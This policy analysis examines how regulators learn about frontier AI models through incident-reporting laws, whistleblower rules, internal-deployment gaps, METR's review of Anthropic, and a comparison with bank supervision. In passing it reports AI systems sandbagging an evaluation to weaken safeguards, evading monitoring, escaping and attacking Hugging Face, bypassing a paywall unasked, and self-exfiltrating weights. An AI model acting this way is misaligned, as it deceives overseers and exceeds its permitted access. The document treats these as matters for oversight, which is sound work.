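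Critics reply that such access lasts only as long as it suits the company. No developer is publicly known to have cancelled an agreement with either institute, but companies took months to deliver what they had promised at Bletchley, and Google left the public unsure about officials' access to Gemini 2.5 Pro. Companies have the strongest incentive to delay when a rival is about to release a model or when the test is likely to go badly, which is also when officials most need the result.

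The government can also let the arrangement lapse. CAISI lost one director within days of hiring him in April 2026 and the next after a few months. ABC News found that its staff have recently had to report informally to the White House. Critics worry that officials there could alter or mute the centre's findings to please the industry, while others think that being closer to the president could bring it more influence and money. In August, Congress began asking why the centre's public reports had stopped.

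The NSA's role in the new framework raises a similar problem. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) points out that the agency both sets the threshold for a covered model and decides which models meet it, with nobody outside to catch a mistake. The article proposes having federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, do the checking, since they already do secret work for the government and don't depend on AI companies for funding. That would add some time and cost, but the threshold could stay classified.

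A law could require developers to tell the institute about each new frontier model and offer it for testing a fixed time before release, and leave the rest to agreement. That would have prevented the delay after Bletchley and most of the argument over Gemini. Companies could still share more than the law required, but they might start to treat the minimum as all they have to do, which is the best argument against such a law. I think the risk is worth taking in Britain, where the institute publishes what it finds and mainly lacks a guarantee of getting the next model in time. In the United States the same law would do less good unless it also required CAISI to publish its findings, since the companies aren't the reason it doesn't publish them now.

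## Hearing about incidents from companies and employees

When something goes wrong outside a test, officials usually learn of it from the developer or from an employee who decides to tell them. The EU, California and New York all require developers to report certain incidents, but their definitions of an incident differ so much that a company may have to report a theft of model weights only to the EU.

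### What developers have to report

| | EU (AI Act and Code of Practice) | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act, from January 2027) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reportable event | Serious incident | Critical safety incident | Critical safety incident |
| The clock starts when the developer | becomes aware of its model's involvement | discovers the incident | determines that one occurred, or has enough facts to reasonably believe so |
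| Deadline | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Deadline if there is imminent danger to life | No separate rule | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Recipient | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | Cal OES; for the 24-hour report, a suitable authority such as the police | The new office in the Department of Financial Services; for the 24-hour report, a suitable authority |

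Under the AI Act, a serious incident is one in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. According to ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 115*, the duty to report covers incidents that result from a model's development as well as from its use. The Act doesn't require reports of lesser incidents, and it doesn't define the word "incident", as the European Commission's draft guidelines, *Bozza di linee guida Commissione UE 23 settembre 2025* (2025), point out.

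Article 55 only requires providers of systemic-risk models to report "without undue delay". The deadlines come from the Code of Practice, in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of model weights
- ten days for a death
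- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights rules

A company has five times as long to report a death as a power cut, presumably because the drafters thought that a failing power grid needs a faster response and that it takes longer to work out whether a chatbot contributed to somebody's death. The company can't wait for proof, because the deadlines also apply once it suspects with reasonable likelihood that its model was a cause.

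In the EU, a company's first report on an incident describes the harm, the chain of events, the model's part in them and the company's response. The company must then update the report at least every four weeks until it has dealt with the incident, and send a final report, including a root cause analysis, within 60 days after that. California and New York require much less: the date, the reasons why the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use. A developer that learns more later may amend its report but doesn't have to.

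A provider that hasn't signed the Code has no fixed deadline for reporting incidents in the EU. It can still use the reporting template that the Commission published in November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*. Under the Code, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. In *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, Act legal doubts whether that will hold in practice. A company's lawyers will probably doubt it too, because the AI Office reads the reports and also prepares the fines.

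SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident, in the California Legislature's text:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

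New York copied this list almost word for word in *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026). Only the fourth kind covers events that neither hurt anyone nor cause a billion dollars in losses, which helps explain why California officials decided the Hugging Face attack fell below the threshold. In the EU, a signatory of the Code would have five days to report a comparable attack, unless the research exemption applied.

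Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026), the office must consider passing incident reports to the state's attorney general. Cal OES may do so but doesn't have to. If New York accepts a federal reporting standard in place of its own, developers will have to send the office copies of their federal reports. California has no such rule, so Cal OES could stop receiving incident reports altogether if California accepts a federal standard.

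### A model that deceives its evaluators

Suppose a developer released a model in January 2027 and is retesting whether it could help a novice make a pathogen. On 1 March the model gets a surprisingly low score. On 8 March staff read its reasoning traces and find that it knew the right answers but gave wrong ones so that the developer would relax its safeguards. On 22 March they finish their investigation and conclude that the model could have helped a novice make a pathogen, though nobody has been harmed.

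In New York the report is probably due on 11 March, 72 hours after the staff read the traces on 8 March, because at that point they had good reason to believe an incident had occurred. California's 15 days run from "discovering" the incident, a term SB 53 doesn't define. The report is due there on 23 March if the company discovered the incident on 8 March, but not until 6 April, almost four weeks after New York's deadline, if it discovered the incident only when the investigation ended.

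All this applies only if the deception meets SB 53's definition, and a lawyer could dispute nearly every part of that definition. The model has to deceive "the frontier developer", so it isn't clear that deceiving an outside evaluator such as UK AISI would count. The model also has to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. A pathogen test is arguably neither a control nor monitoring, although that argument is weak if the company uses the score to decide which safeguards to apply. The company must also judge whether the deception shows a material increase in catastrophic risk, and SB 53 provides no measure for that.

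The exception for tests applies only to an evaluation designed to elicit the deception. The pathogen test measured knowledge, so the exception shouldn't apply. If the developer had designed the test to see whether the model would hide its abilities, it wouldn't have to report the result, however alarming. The exception also covers the simulated tasks in the detailed summary quoted earlier, in which a model tried six times to avoid monitoring. The exception is reasonable because without it, the companies that looked hardest for deception would file the most reports and might look less hard. But with it, Cal OES may not get an incident report about the clearest evidence of deception a company has.

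In the EU the deception isn't a serious incident, since it caused none of the listed harms, but it would probably count as a "near miss", which the Code defines as a situation where a serious incident could have happened but didn't. A signatory has to update its Model Report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that its argument for the model's safety no longer holds, and the European Commission gives near misses and faulty evaluations as examples. The Code allows "a reasonable amount of time" to complete the update and then five business days to send it. If the company took four weeks from 22 March to complete it, the AI Office would hear by 26 April. That is much later than New York would hear, but the update should explain the problem far better than a short and plain statement would.

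### Stolen weights

Now suppose that on 8 March the developer discovers instead that hackers have copied the model's weights, and nobody has been hurt so far.

A signatory of the Code should report the theft to the AI Office by 13 March. The Code's definition of exfiltration covers both an outsider who takes the weights and a model that copies itself out of secure storage. The legal basis is somewhat doubtful, because the Code provides that the AI Act's definitions prevail over its own, and the Act's definition of a serious incident doesn't mention weights. A company could argue that a theft alone doesn't count unless it causes serious harm to property. That argument would be unconvincing from a signatory, which agreed to a five-day deadline for exactly this event, but a company that never signed could try it.

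California and New York require a developer to report the theft of a model only if it results in death or bodily injury. If the thief used the model to injure someone a year later, the developer would have to report within 15 days (California) or 72 hours (New York) of finding out. By then, a warning would be of little use to police or hospitals.

The developer's financial loss probably doesn't change this. Both laws count intangible property, and a frontier model's weights may well be worth more than $1 billion. But a catastrophic risk requires the model itself to do something, such as committing theft without human oversight, and here the hackers committed the theft. It would be a closer case if a model copied its own weights out of the company's systems. A court would then have to decide whether a company has "lost" property when it still has the original.

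Investors might hear about a theft from a developer's own systems before Cal OES does, because the SEC's four-day disclosure rule for listed companies covers such thefts if the developer considers them material.

### What employees can tell American authorities

All these deadlines depend on the company's judgement of what happened. An employee who disagrees with that judgement may be the only other person who knows about the incident.

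SB 53 protects "covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A safety researcher would normally qualify. A contractor who grades the model's answers isn't an employee, and an engineer who maintains the training software may not have those responsibilities.

A covered employee can make a protected disclosure to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague who has the power to investigate or correct the problem. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe either that the developer has violated SB 53 or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk. The second ground applies even if the company has broken no law, and it covers any foundation model the developer builds, including models below the compute threshold. An employee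 could therefore warn the state about a dangerous small model that the company has no duty to report.

Cal OES isn't on the list of recipients, which is strange since it receives the incident reports. An older California law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, partly makes up for this omission. It protects employees of all kinds who report a suspected violation of the law to a government agency, so it would probably cover a researcher who told Cal OES that the company had concealed a reportable incident. It is less helpful to someone worried about a danger that doesn't involve breaking the law.

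Developers can't use contracts or internal policies to prevent protected disclosures, and they have to inform covered employees of their rights. Large developers must also run an internal channel that lets these employees raise concerns anonymously. Each month, they have to tell the employee what they have done about the concern. Each quarter, they have to share the disclosures and responses with their officers and directors, except anyone the employee has accused, which would make it hard for a director to claim later that nobody had mentioned the problem.

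An employee who suffers retaliation can sue. The employee need only show that the disclosure more likely than not contributed to the company's action. The company must then prove, by the stricter standard of "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have done the same for legitimate, independent reasons. A judge can order a temporary remedy while the case continues, and must consider whether the company's conduct will deter other covered employees from speaking up.

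New York's final act has no whistleblower protections, as MultiState notes. Employees there can still rely on section 740 of the state's Labor Law, which protects workers who tell a public body about a legal violation or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. Section 740 also covers independent contractors, so a contractor who works on safety tests may be better protected in New York than in California.

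### Reporting to the AI Office

Article 87 of the AI Act, reproduced in DATUREX's *Reporting of infringements and protection of reporting persons* (2024), applies the EU's 2019 whistleblower directive to breaches of the Act. The directive protects a wider group than SB 53 does, including contractors and suppliers. To be protected, people need reasonable grounds to believe that their information is true, and they can go straight to an authority without reporting to the company first. If an employer dismisses an employee who reported a breach, it must prove that it had another good reason. In some cases, such as an imminent danger to the public, the directive also protects people who go to the press.

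The AI Office opened its whistleblower tool in November 2025. *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) lists employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies among those who can use it. They can write in any official EU language and attach documents. According to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* page, they can also answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox while remaining anonymous. Officials can therefore ask an anonymous engineer which log to request, then demand it from the company under Article 91.

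For the first eight months, people who used the tool had no protection under the directive, because it applied to the AI Act only from August 2026. Digital Watch's *EU unveils AI whistleblower tool* warned that early whistleblowers would be exposed to retaliation. Some whistleblowers may still be exposed, because each member state has to put the directive into national law and artificialintelligenceact.eu expects that some could be late. An employee could argue that Article 87 applies directly without national law, but a court would have to agree. The chairs of the group that drafted the Code's safety chapter had also asked for the tool to give users the same rights as national channels, including response times. On its page, the Commission promises updates but mentions no deadline.

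The people with the most to report mostly work in California. A researcher there who sends evidence to the AI Office can't easily enforce European employment rights against an American employer. SB 53 doesn't cover that report either, because the "federal authority" it refers to is almost certainly an American one. The tool's anonymity therefore protects the researcher more than the directive does.

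### The dismissals at OpenAI

In the autumn of 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Balesni had co-authored the study of covert actions by AI models described earlier. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) reported the dismissals on 2 October, and both sides gave their accounts a week later.

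OpenAI wrote on X that it had "parted ways" with the three after an investigation found that they had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, which it called a breach of trust. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to the Associated Press report in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI didn't say what the information was.

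Huo (2026) reports in *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* that the researchers say OpenAI punished them for being outspoken about safety. Korbak wrote that he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep it possible to monitor AI models. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the researchers said that Balesni had carefully removed sensitive details before sharing material. They also feared that the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged others from disagreeing openly about safety.

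Outsiders can't tell who is right without knowing what the three shared. A company has good reasons to control what its employees tell outsiders, since a careless message could help someone steal a model or bypass its safeguards. An employee could also have permission to talk to an evaluator and still tell it something they shouldn't. But if OpenAI had clear policies on this, it is hard to see why it couldn't have told Korbak which one he broke.

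The dispute matters to regulators because both outside evaluators and government testers depend on frank conversations with engineers. If staff think they could be fired for saying the wrong thing, they will send every question to the legal department. The company could still truthfully say that it gave the evaluator full access. Written rules on what staff may discuss, agreed with the evaluator beforehand, would protect both sides better than an investigation afterwards.

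SB 53 would probably not protect what the researchers told METR. They were very likely covered employees, but METR is a private organisation and isn't one of the recipients the law lists. The information would also have to concern a catastrophic risk or a violation of the law, and general work on how to monitor models might not qualify. They would have a stronger case if they had warned a manager about a specific danger before OpenAI dismissed them, but the published accounts don't settle whether they did. If they did, OpenAI would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway, and a serious breach of its information policy could be that proof. The EU directive is unlikely to help if the three worked in the United States.

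Whether an employee has any protection can therefore depend on the evaluator. An employee who tells CAISI that a test was misleading is talking to a federal authority, but one who tells METR or UK AISI is not. Employees who talk to the FTC about the incidents it is investigating are also talking to a federal authority. California could fix this gap by expanding the list of recipients to include evaluators the developer has invited. Developers would presumably object that they would then invite fewer evaluators, and some might, but these evaluators have already signed confidentiality agreements and are a smaller risk than the press.

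### What a count of incidents would mean

Officials have published very little about how often companies report incidents or employees make disclosures. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page does not give the number of reports. Cal OES's first annual report is due in January 2027, as is the California Attorney General's first report on employees' disclosures. New York's first report is due a year later. The closest thing to a count so far comes from a lawsuit, not the reporting system, in which California alleges that OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

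When the first numbers appear they will probably be low, and it will be tempting to conclude that incidents are rare. The number of reports is roughly:

reports = incidents × share the company detects × share that meets the definition

Suppose one company has 100 incidents in a year and detects 20% of them, while another has 25 and detects 80%. If one in ten detected incidents meets the legal definition, each company files two reports, although the first had four times as many incidents. If the first company then improved its monitoring and also detected 80%, it would file eight reports and look more dangerous, even though the better monitoring had made it safer.

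There is some evidence that companies can fail to notice incidents. According to the complaint from the California Attorney General's Office, hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days, and OpenAI says it learned of this only when Hugging Face told it days later. The complaint also alleges that in the preceding weeks OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. The reporting deadline doesn't start until a company notices an incident, so poor monitoring is also the easiest way to avoid it. To prevent this, the Code requires signatories to check police and media reports, social media and research papers for incidents that involve their models. In California and New York, members of the public, including victims such as Hugging Face, can also report incidents, but officials don't have to review those reports.

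The definitions could reduce the count even more. Quite possibly none of the 80 alleged losses of control met California's threshold, in which case a report of zero incidents would be accurate but almost useless. A low number of employee disclosures would be just as ambiguous, because staff might have few concerns or might be deterred by what happened to Korbak, Wang and Balesni.

An official could start to distinguish between these explanations by asking each company how many near misses it recorded and how it looked for them. The AI Office gets part of the answer in the final report on a serious incident, which must include any related patterns the company has found, such as data on near misses. It can demand more under Article 91, while Cal OES can only request the information.

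## Learning about models used only inside the company

A developer's staff may use a model for months before its release, and some models are never released. OpenAI's employees had GPT-4 for six months before the public did, as Pistillo (2025) notes in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, a legal memorandum from the research organisation Apollo Research.

In August 2026 Anthropic reported that it used its most capable models extensively in-house for research and engineering, and that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code merged into its production codebases, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). A model used this way works on the company's own systems, often with permissions that no customer would get, and it may help build its successor. An official who first learns of the model when it is released is too late to question those permissions.

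Internal use has already caused trouble. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that during an internal statistics project at Anthropic, Claude bypassed a paywall to collect vote counts from the state of Georgia, although nobody had asked it to. It did not access individual voters' records. The same page describes a three-week exercise at OpenAI in which two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, found weaknesses in the system that monitored the company's internal agents. OpenAI says it has patched the ones that affected its live systems, but METR has not verified this.

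### Whether EU law covers purely internal use

California's SB 53 explicitly mentions internal use, but the EU AI Act does not, and lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers a model that only the developer's staff use.

The Act applies to companies that place a general-purpose model "on the market" in the EU. Its rules for AI systems, the products built on models, are broader and also apply when somebody puts a system into service or uses it in the EU, according to the European Commission's *Scope and objectives* page. The duties on systemic risk belong to the narrower rules for models.

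A developer that wants to keep an internal model outside the Act has a good textual argument. Placing a model on the market means supplying it for the first time for distribution or use on the EU market in the course of a commercial activity, and a company that gives a model to its own engineers isn't obviously supplying it to a market. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Recital 97 adds that the duties on models should not apply when a company uses its own model for "purely internal processes" that are not essential for offering a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights.

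The best argument for the opposite view also starts from those two provisos. The Commission's 2025 guidelines treat a model as placed on the market if a company uses it in internal processes essential to a product or service for third parties. If a model writes most of the code behind a commercial chatbot, the AI Office could reasonably call that use essential. The company would reply that its engineers could write the same code themselves, only more slowly. The Office's argument seems stronger for a model that maintains a live product than for one that only runs experiments.

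Pistillo proposes another route, through the Act's rules for systems. "Putting into service" includes supplying a system "for own use in the Union", so a developer that builds its unreleased model into a coding tool and gives the tool to staff in Paris has arguably put a system into service. Recital 97 treats a model as placed on the market when its provider builds it into such a system, so the duties on models might also apply. But the recital's exception for purely internal processes applies "in any case", and a company would surely cite that wording.

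Apollo Research adds that the Act may apply even if the system runs abroad, as long as staff in the EU use its output. The law firm Slaughter and May calls this part of the Act difficult. Legislators included it partly to stop companies from sending EU data abroad for processing and bringing the results back, but its wording could cover much more. The provision covers only systems, so it wouldn't by itself require a developer to assess the model's systemic risks.

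Even on Pistillo's broad reading, two exceptions remain. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development, but in Pistillo's view only until the company starts to use the model internally. Article 2(6) exempts models and systems that a company develops and puts into service for the "sole purpose" of scientific research and development. A model that also answers legal questions or writes production code would not qualify, nor would one that the company built to sell. A model built only to do AI research, and never sold, might qualify. That would be unfortunate, because of all internal uses, many researchers worry most about using models to design and train more capable ones.

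The law is clearer when the company does intend to release the model in the EU. Article 55 covers risks from a model's development, and the Code of Practice requires signatories to assess risks along "the entire model lifecycle" and to continue using a model only if they judge those risks acceptable. The Code also lists the ability to automate AI research among the sources of systemic risk. But a signatory doesn't have to send the AI Office its Model Report until release, so the Office may not see the risk assessment until many months after the duty to assess begins.

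Notification can come much earlier, as soon as the company knows that training will cross the compute threshold. But a company that hasn't decided whether to offer the model in Europe can argue that it isn't yet the provider of a model that the Act covers, and no court has ruled on this.

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) examines the rules for frontier AI in the EU, California and New York, and identifies this uncertainty about scope as one of three weaknesses. The others are that companies assess compliance at fixed points while an internal model keeps changing, and that regulators know much less than the company does. Even if a court settled the question of scope in the AI Office's favour, the Office would still need to find out that the model exists.

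### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR staff were invited to carry out what is so far the most detailed outside examination of internal use. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, they examined whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that member's work.

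Anthropic gave METR measurements from several stages of training, figures for the computing power it used, and benchmark scores for unreleased models. METR also saw staffing data, employee surveys and forecasts for a future model, and held about 15 interviews. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that METR learned when each model became available to most employees, a date that outsiders almost never get. METR didn't ask for access to the unreleased models and didn't receive it.

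The main measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast the scores rose before and after October 2025:

acceleration = recent rise per year / earlier rise per year

If scores rose by 10 points a year and then by 19, for example, the acceleration would be 1.9, which is METR's central estimate. The 95% confidence interval, 1.5 to 2.8, covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable choices in the analysis gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4.

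Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the released models alone could be explained by one sudden jump in an otherwise steady pace. That explanation no longer fits when the internal models are included. An official who could see only released models might therefore have missed much of the change.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The team was not unanimous, and it would not have been surprised by a speedup closer to 1.3 or 3 times. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speedup. Its rough guess is that AI assistance accounted for 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. On a simple reading, if the pace rose from 1 to 2, AI assistance added 0.8, and the pace would have been 1.2 without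 it.

The blogger nostalgebraist suggests instead, in a running thread of notes called *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, that Anthropic may have got the same one-time benefit as OpenAI a year later. OpenAI's progress on the ordinary version of the index roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced models trained to reason before they answer, while Anthropic's doubled only in late 2025. METR also thinks that factors other than AI assistance probably played a large part in late 2025, so the disagreement is mainly about what has kept the pace up since then. Records of how much each change in training contributed would help settle it, but outsiders can't see them.

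### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't already public, but METR could disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny, the removed evidence included key intermediate measurements, estimates of the contribution from better algorithms, and details of forecasts and possible bottlenecks.

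*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found nothing obvious that would stop the acceleration of AI development from continuing over the next year, but readers can't check which bottlenecks METR considered.

Anthropic's stated reason for withholding the evidence was that it could help other developers move faster. This is more than an ordinary trade secret claim, because anyone worried about the speed of AI progress should also worry about publishing information that would increase it. That is a good reason to withhold the evidence from the public, but a weak one for withholding it from officials who are legally bound to secrecy.

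Anthropic also controlled what METR could examine. Halfway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety work and making models more capable. METR had not reached a conclusion and had no way to insist that the check continue. METR also acknowledged that it could lose future access to companies if it criticised redactions.

### The August risk report

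During the same project, METR read the private version of a risk report that Anthropic had published with redactions in August. In the public version, Anthropic stated that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of ...".

The private version was less definite. According to Brinsa, its central estimate was just below 2, and Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low. But Anthropic added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private report's figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

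The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either number, but it mattered because 2 is the threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that the company meets the threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and if AI is a plausible cause. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, concluded from it that Anthropic had already met the threshold. Earlier in the week of Cotra's post, Anthropic had told investors only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, four days after the post, Anthropic said in its amended S-1 that it had done so.

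In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but thinks those models had plausibly crossed the early warning threshold by then. Anthropic's public statement was probably not false, since it matched the central estimate, but it left out the company's doubt.

METR had been more critical of Anthropic's previous risk report, from February. In a May review, METR (2026) found that the evidence didn't adequately support the report's conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model, and METR objected to the small sample and the company's framing of the questions. Brinsa gives an example of the problem from the later assessment. In informal polls in October, staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about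 12 times faster at their own work, while METR put the acceleration of the company's progress at about 2. The two figures can differ because an engineer who writes code 12 times faster may still wait just as long for a training run to finish.

### Who could have compelled the same evidence

On 27 November, Liam Byrne, chair of a British House of Commons committee, asked Anthropic for an unredacted copy of the report. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December in a letter titled *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. White accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify and called this a trade-off that the company continues to assess. Byrne (2026) replied the same day, in a letter with the same title, that commercial sensitivity was no reason to refuse a confidential copy, and asked for one by 11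 December.

Byrne's letters are requests, but Commons committees can order people to produce documents. In 2018 another committee used this power to obtain internal Facebook papers from an American businessman visiting London. But enforcement is weak. The House can find someone in contempt, but it last fined anyone in 1666, and its orders have little force against a company whose records are in San Francisco.

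In the United States, a congressional committee could subpoena evidence about these models, as the journalist Kelsey Piper has proposed and Mowshowitz has urged. It would need a legitimate legislative purpose, which it could easily show while Congress is considering AI bills, but it wouldn't need to suspect a violation. This is probably the most direct legal route to the evidence, although the committee could make what it receives public.

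The FTC could obtain nearly as much information. Its demand for testimony from Anthropic's executives, which Curi reported, came three days before METR finished its work. But the FTC would have to make an awkward connection between the speed of Anthropic's research and a possible deception of consumers. The California Attorney General might find the connection easier, because SB 53 forbids misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Subpoenaing the private August report would be a natural way to check whether the public version was misleading.

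For models on the EU market, the AI Office could demand Anthropic's internal estimates under Article 91, because the Code names the automation of AI research as a source of systemic risk. Whether it could demand the scores of unreleased models depends on whether the law covers those models, which is unsettled. It couldn't require the researchers to give interviews. Cal OES, UK AISI and CAISI had no power to demand any of this evidence.

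METR gives technical assistance to the AI Office and works with UK AISI, but it presumably can't pass on what Anthropic showed it in confidence. An official with a subpoena could have insisted on the check of computing power that Anthropic dropped. But researchers were willing to explain the numbers to METR, and a company under investigation would probably have sent its lawyers to those meetings.

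### One model from January to July

Suppose that in 2027 a large American developer trains a model it intends to sell in the EU. The company has signed the Code, has agreements with both institutes, and sends Cal OES a summary every quarter. Training crosses the EU and California thresholds in January. Staff start using the model in March, UK AISI tests it in June, and the company releases it in July.

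| | AI Office | Cal OES | UK AISI | CAISI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January: training crosses the thresholds | Required: notice of the model and its estimated compute, probably sent before January | Nothing required about this model | Voluntary: whatever the company mentions | Voluntary: whatever the company mentions |
| March: internal use begins | No notice required. Uncertain: whether the company must answer questions about internal use before release | Required: a summary of any assessment of the risk from internal use, probably in April. Uncertain: whether it names the model | Voluntary: whatever the company mentions | Voluntary: whatever the company mentions |
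| June: UK AISI tests the model | Uncertain: whether it hears of the test before July | Nothing required about the test | Voluntary: what an early version can do in the areas tested | Uncertain: whether the company offers it a test or lets it see the British results |
| July: release | Required: technical documents if the Office asks. Voluntary, under the Code: the Model Report | Required: a public transparency report, which anyone can read | Voluntary: what changed after the test | Voluntary: what changed since any test of its own |

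The AI Office is in the best position in January, when it knows that the model exists and the company is still deciding how to use it. An official can use the notice to ask when internal use will start, what the model will be allowed to do and who will monitor it. The company might object that it is still doing exempt research, but it would have a weak case for refusing to answer at all, because it plans to release the model in the EU and has promised to assess risks throughout the model's life.

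If the Office doesn't ask, it may hear nothing more about this model until July. But a Model Report has to outline how the company plans to develop the model it covers over the next six months, including with the help of other models, so a report on an older model might reveal that the company is using a newer one to improve it.

In April, Cal OES might receive a detailed account of the first weeks of internal use, or only two sentences that would apply equally well to the previous model. It couldn't require more detail.

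UK AISI gets to test the model in June, about three months after staff first used it. It may learn more about the model's hacking ability than any other authority, but its test may not show which internal systems the model has been working on since March. CAISI may know as much as UK AISI or nothing, depending on what the company offers. If UK AISI wrote a report for the company, the AI Office could see it in July, because signatories attach outside evaluations to the Model Report.

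By then, the model has been in use for about four months. METR estimates that progress at Anthropic is twice as fast as it used to be. At that pace, a developer gains as much in four months as it once did in eight. The developer's staff may already be working with the next model by the time officials have read the Model Report.

Now suppose the company decides in June to use the model only internally. It no longer has to publish a transparency report in California, and it can argue that it never owed the AI Office a Model Report or even the notice it sent in January. UK AISI keeps its results if the test went ahead, but it can't require another test when the model changes. The company's only remaining regular duty to tell any of these four authorities about the model would be the quarterly summary to Cal OES.

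## How far these powers fall short of bank supervision

A large bank must give its supervisors far more than a quarterly summary. It reports in a form they choose, opens all its records to their examiners, and may have dozens of examiners working in its offices all year. Governments have watched banks closely for more than a century, so bank supervision is a useful measure of how much officials could learn about a company if the law let them.

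### What a bank supervisor can see

Every insured bank in the United States files a Call Report each quarter, a set of standard tables on its loans, deposits, losses and capital. The report is due about 30 days after the quarter ends, and anyone can download it. Because all banks use the same definitions, an analyst can compare hundreds of them and spot one whose property loans are growing suspiciously fast. The largest banks also send daily figures on their cash and short-term borrowing to the Federal Reserve (the Fed), the US central bank.

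Examiners then check the numbers on site. Federal law (12 U.S.C. 1820(d)) requires a full-scope, on-site examination of each insured bank at least once every 12 months, or every 18 months for smaller banks in good condition. These examinations are required even if nothing has gone wrong. The banking agencies can also take testimony under oath about any of the bank's affairs. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits, can charge the bank for the cost of its examinations.

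The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises national banks under a power that dates to 1864. The U.S. Code's *Appointment of examiners; examination of member banks, State banks, and trust companies* lets OCC examiners make "a thorough examination of all the affairs of the bank" and question officers under oath. They can also examine the bank's affiliates. If an affiliate refuses, the bank faces a penalty of up to $5,000 a day, which is small for a large bank, but it could also lose its right to operate as a bank.

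The OCC keeps resident examiners at the largest banks, so examination there is effectively continuous. It had about 65 at JPMorgan Chase in 2012.

In the euro area, the European Central Bank (ECB) directly supervises the most significant banks, about 110 of them, under Regulation 1024/2013. Article 10 lets it require all the information it needs for its tasks, including regular reports in a format it specifies. Companies that do outsourced work for a bank must also provide information. Under Article 11 the ECB can examine books and records and obtain oral explanations from staff, and under Article 12 it can inspect premises, without warning if necessary. A joint team of ECB and national staff monitors each bank from year to year.

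British supervisors can also get outside help with questions they lack the time or skill to answer. Section 166 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 lets them require a regulated firm to provide a report by a "skilled person", often an accountancy or consultancy, or appoint the skilled person themselves. In both cases the supervisor chooses the question and the regulated firm pays for the report. After complaints that Royal Bank of Scotland had mistreated struggling small businesses, the regulator used this power to have consultants review a sample of customers' files.

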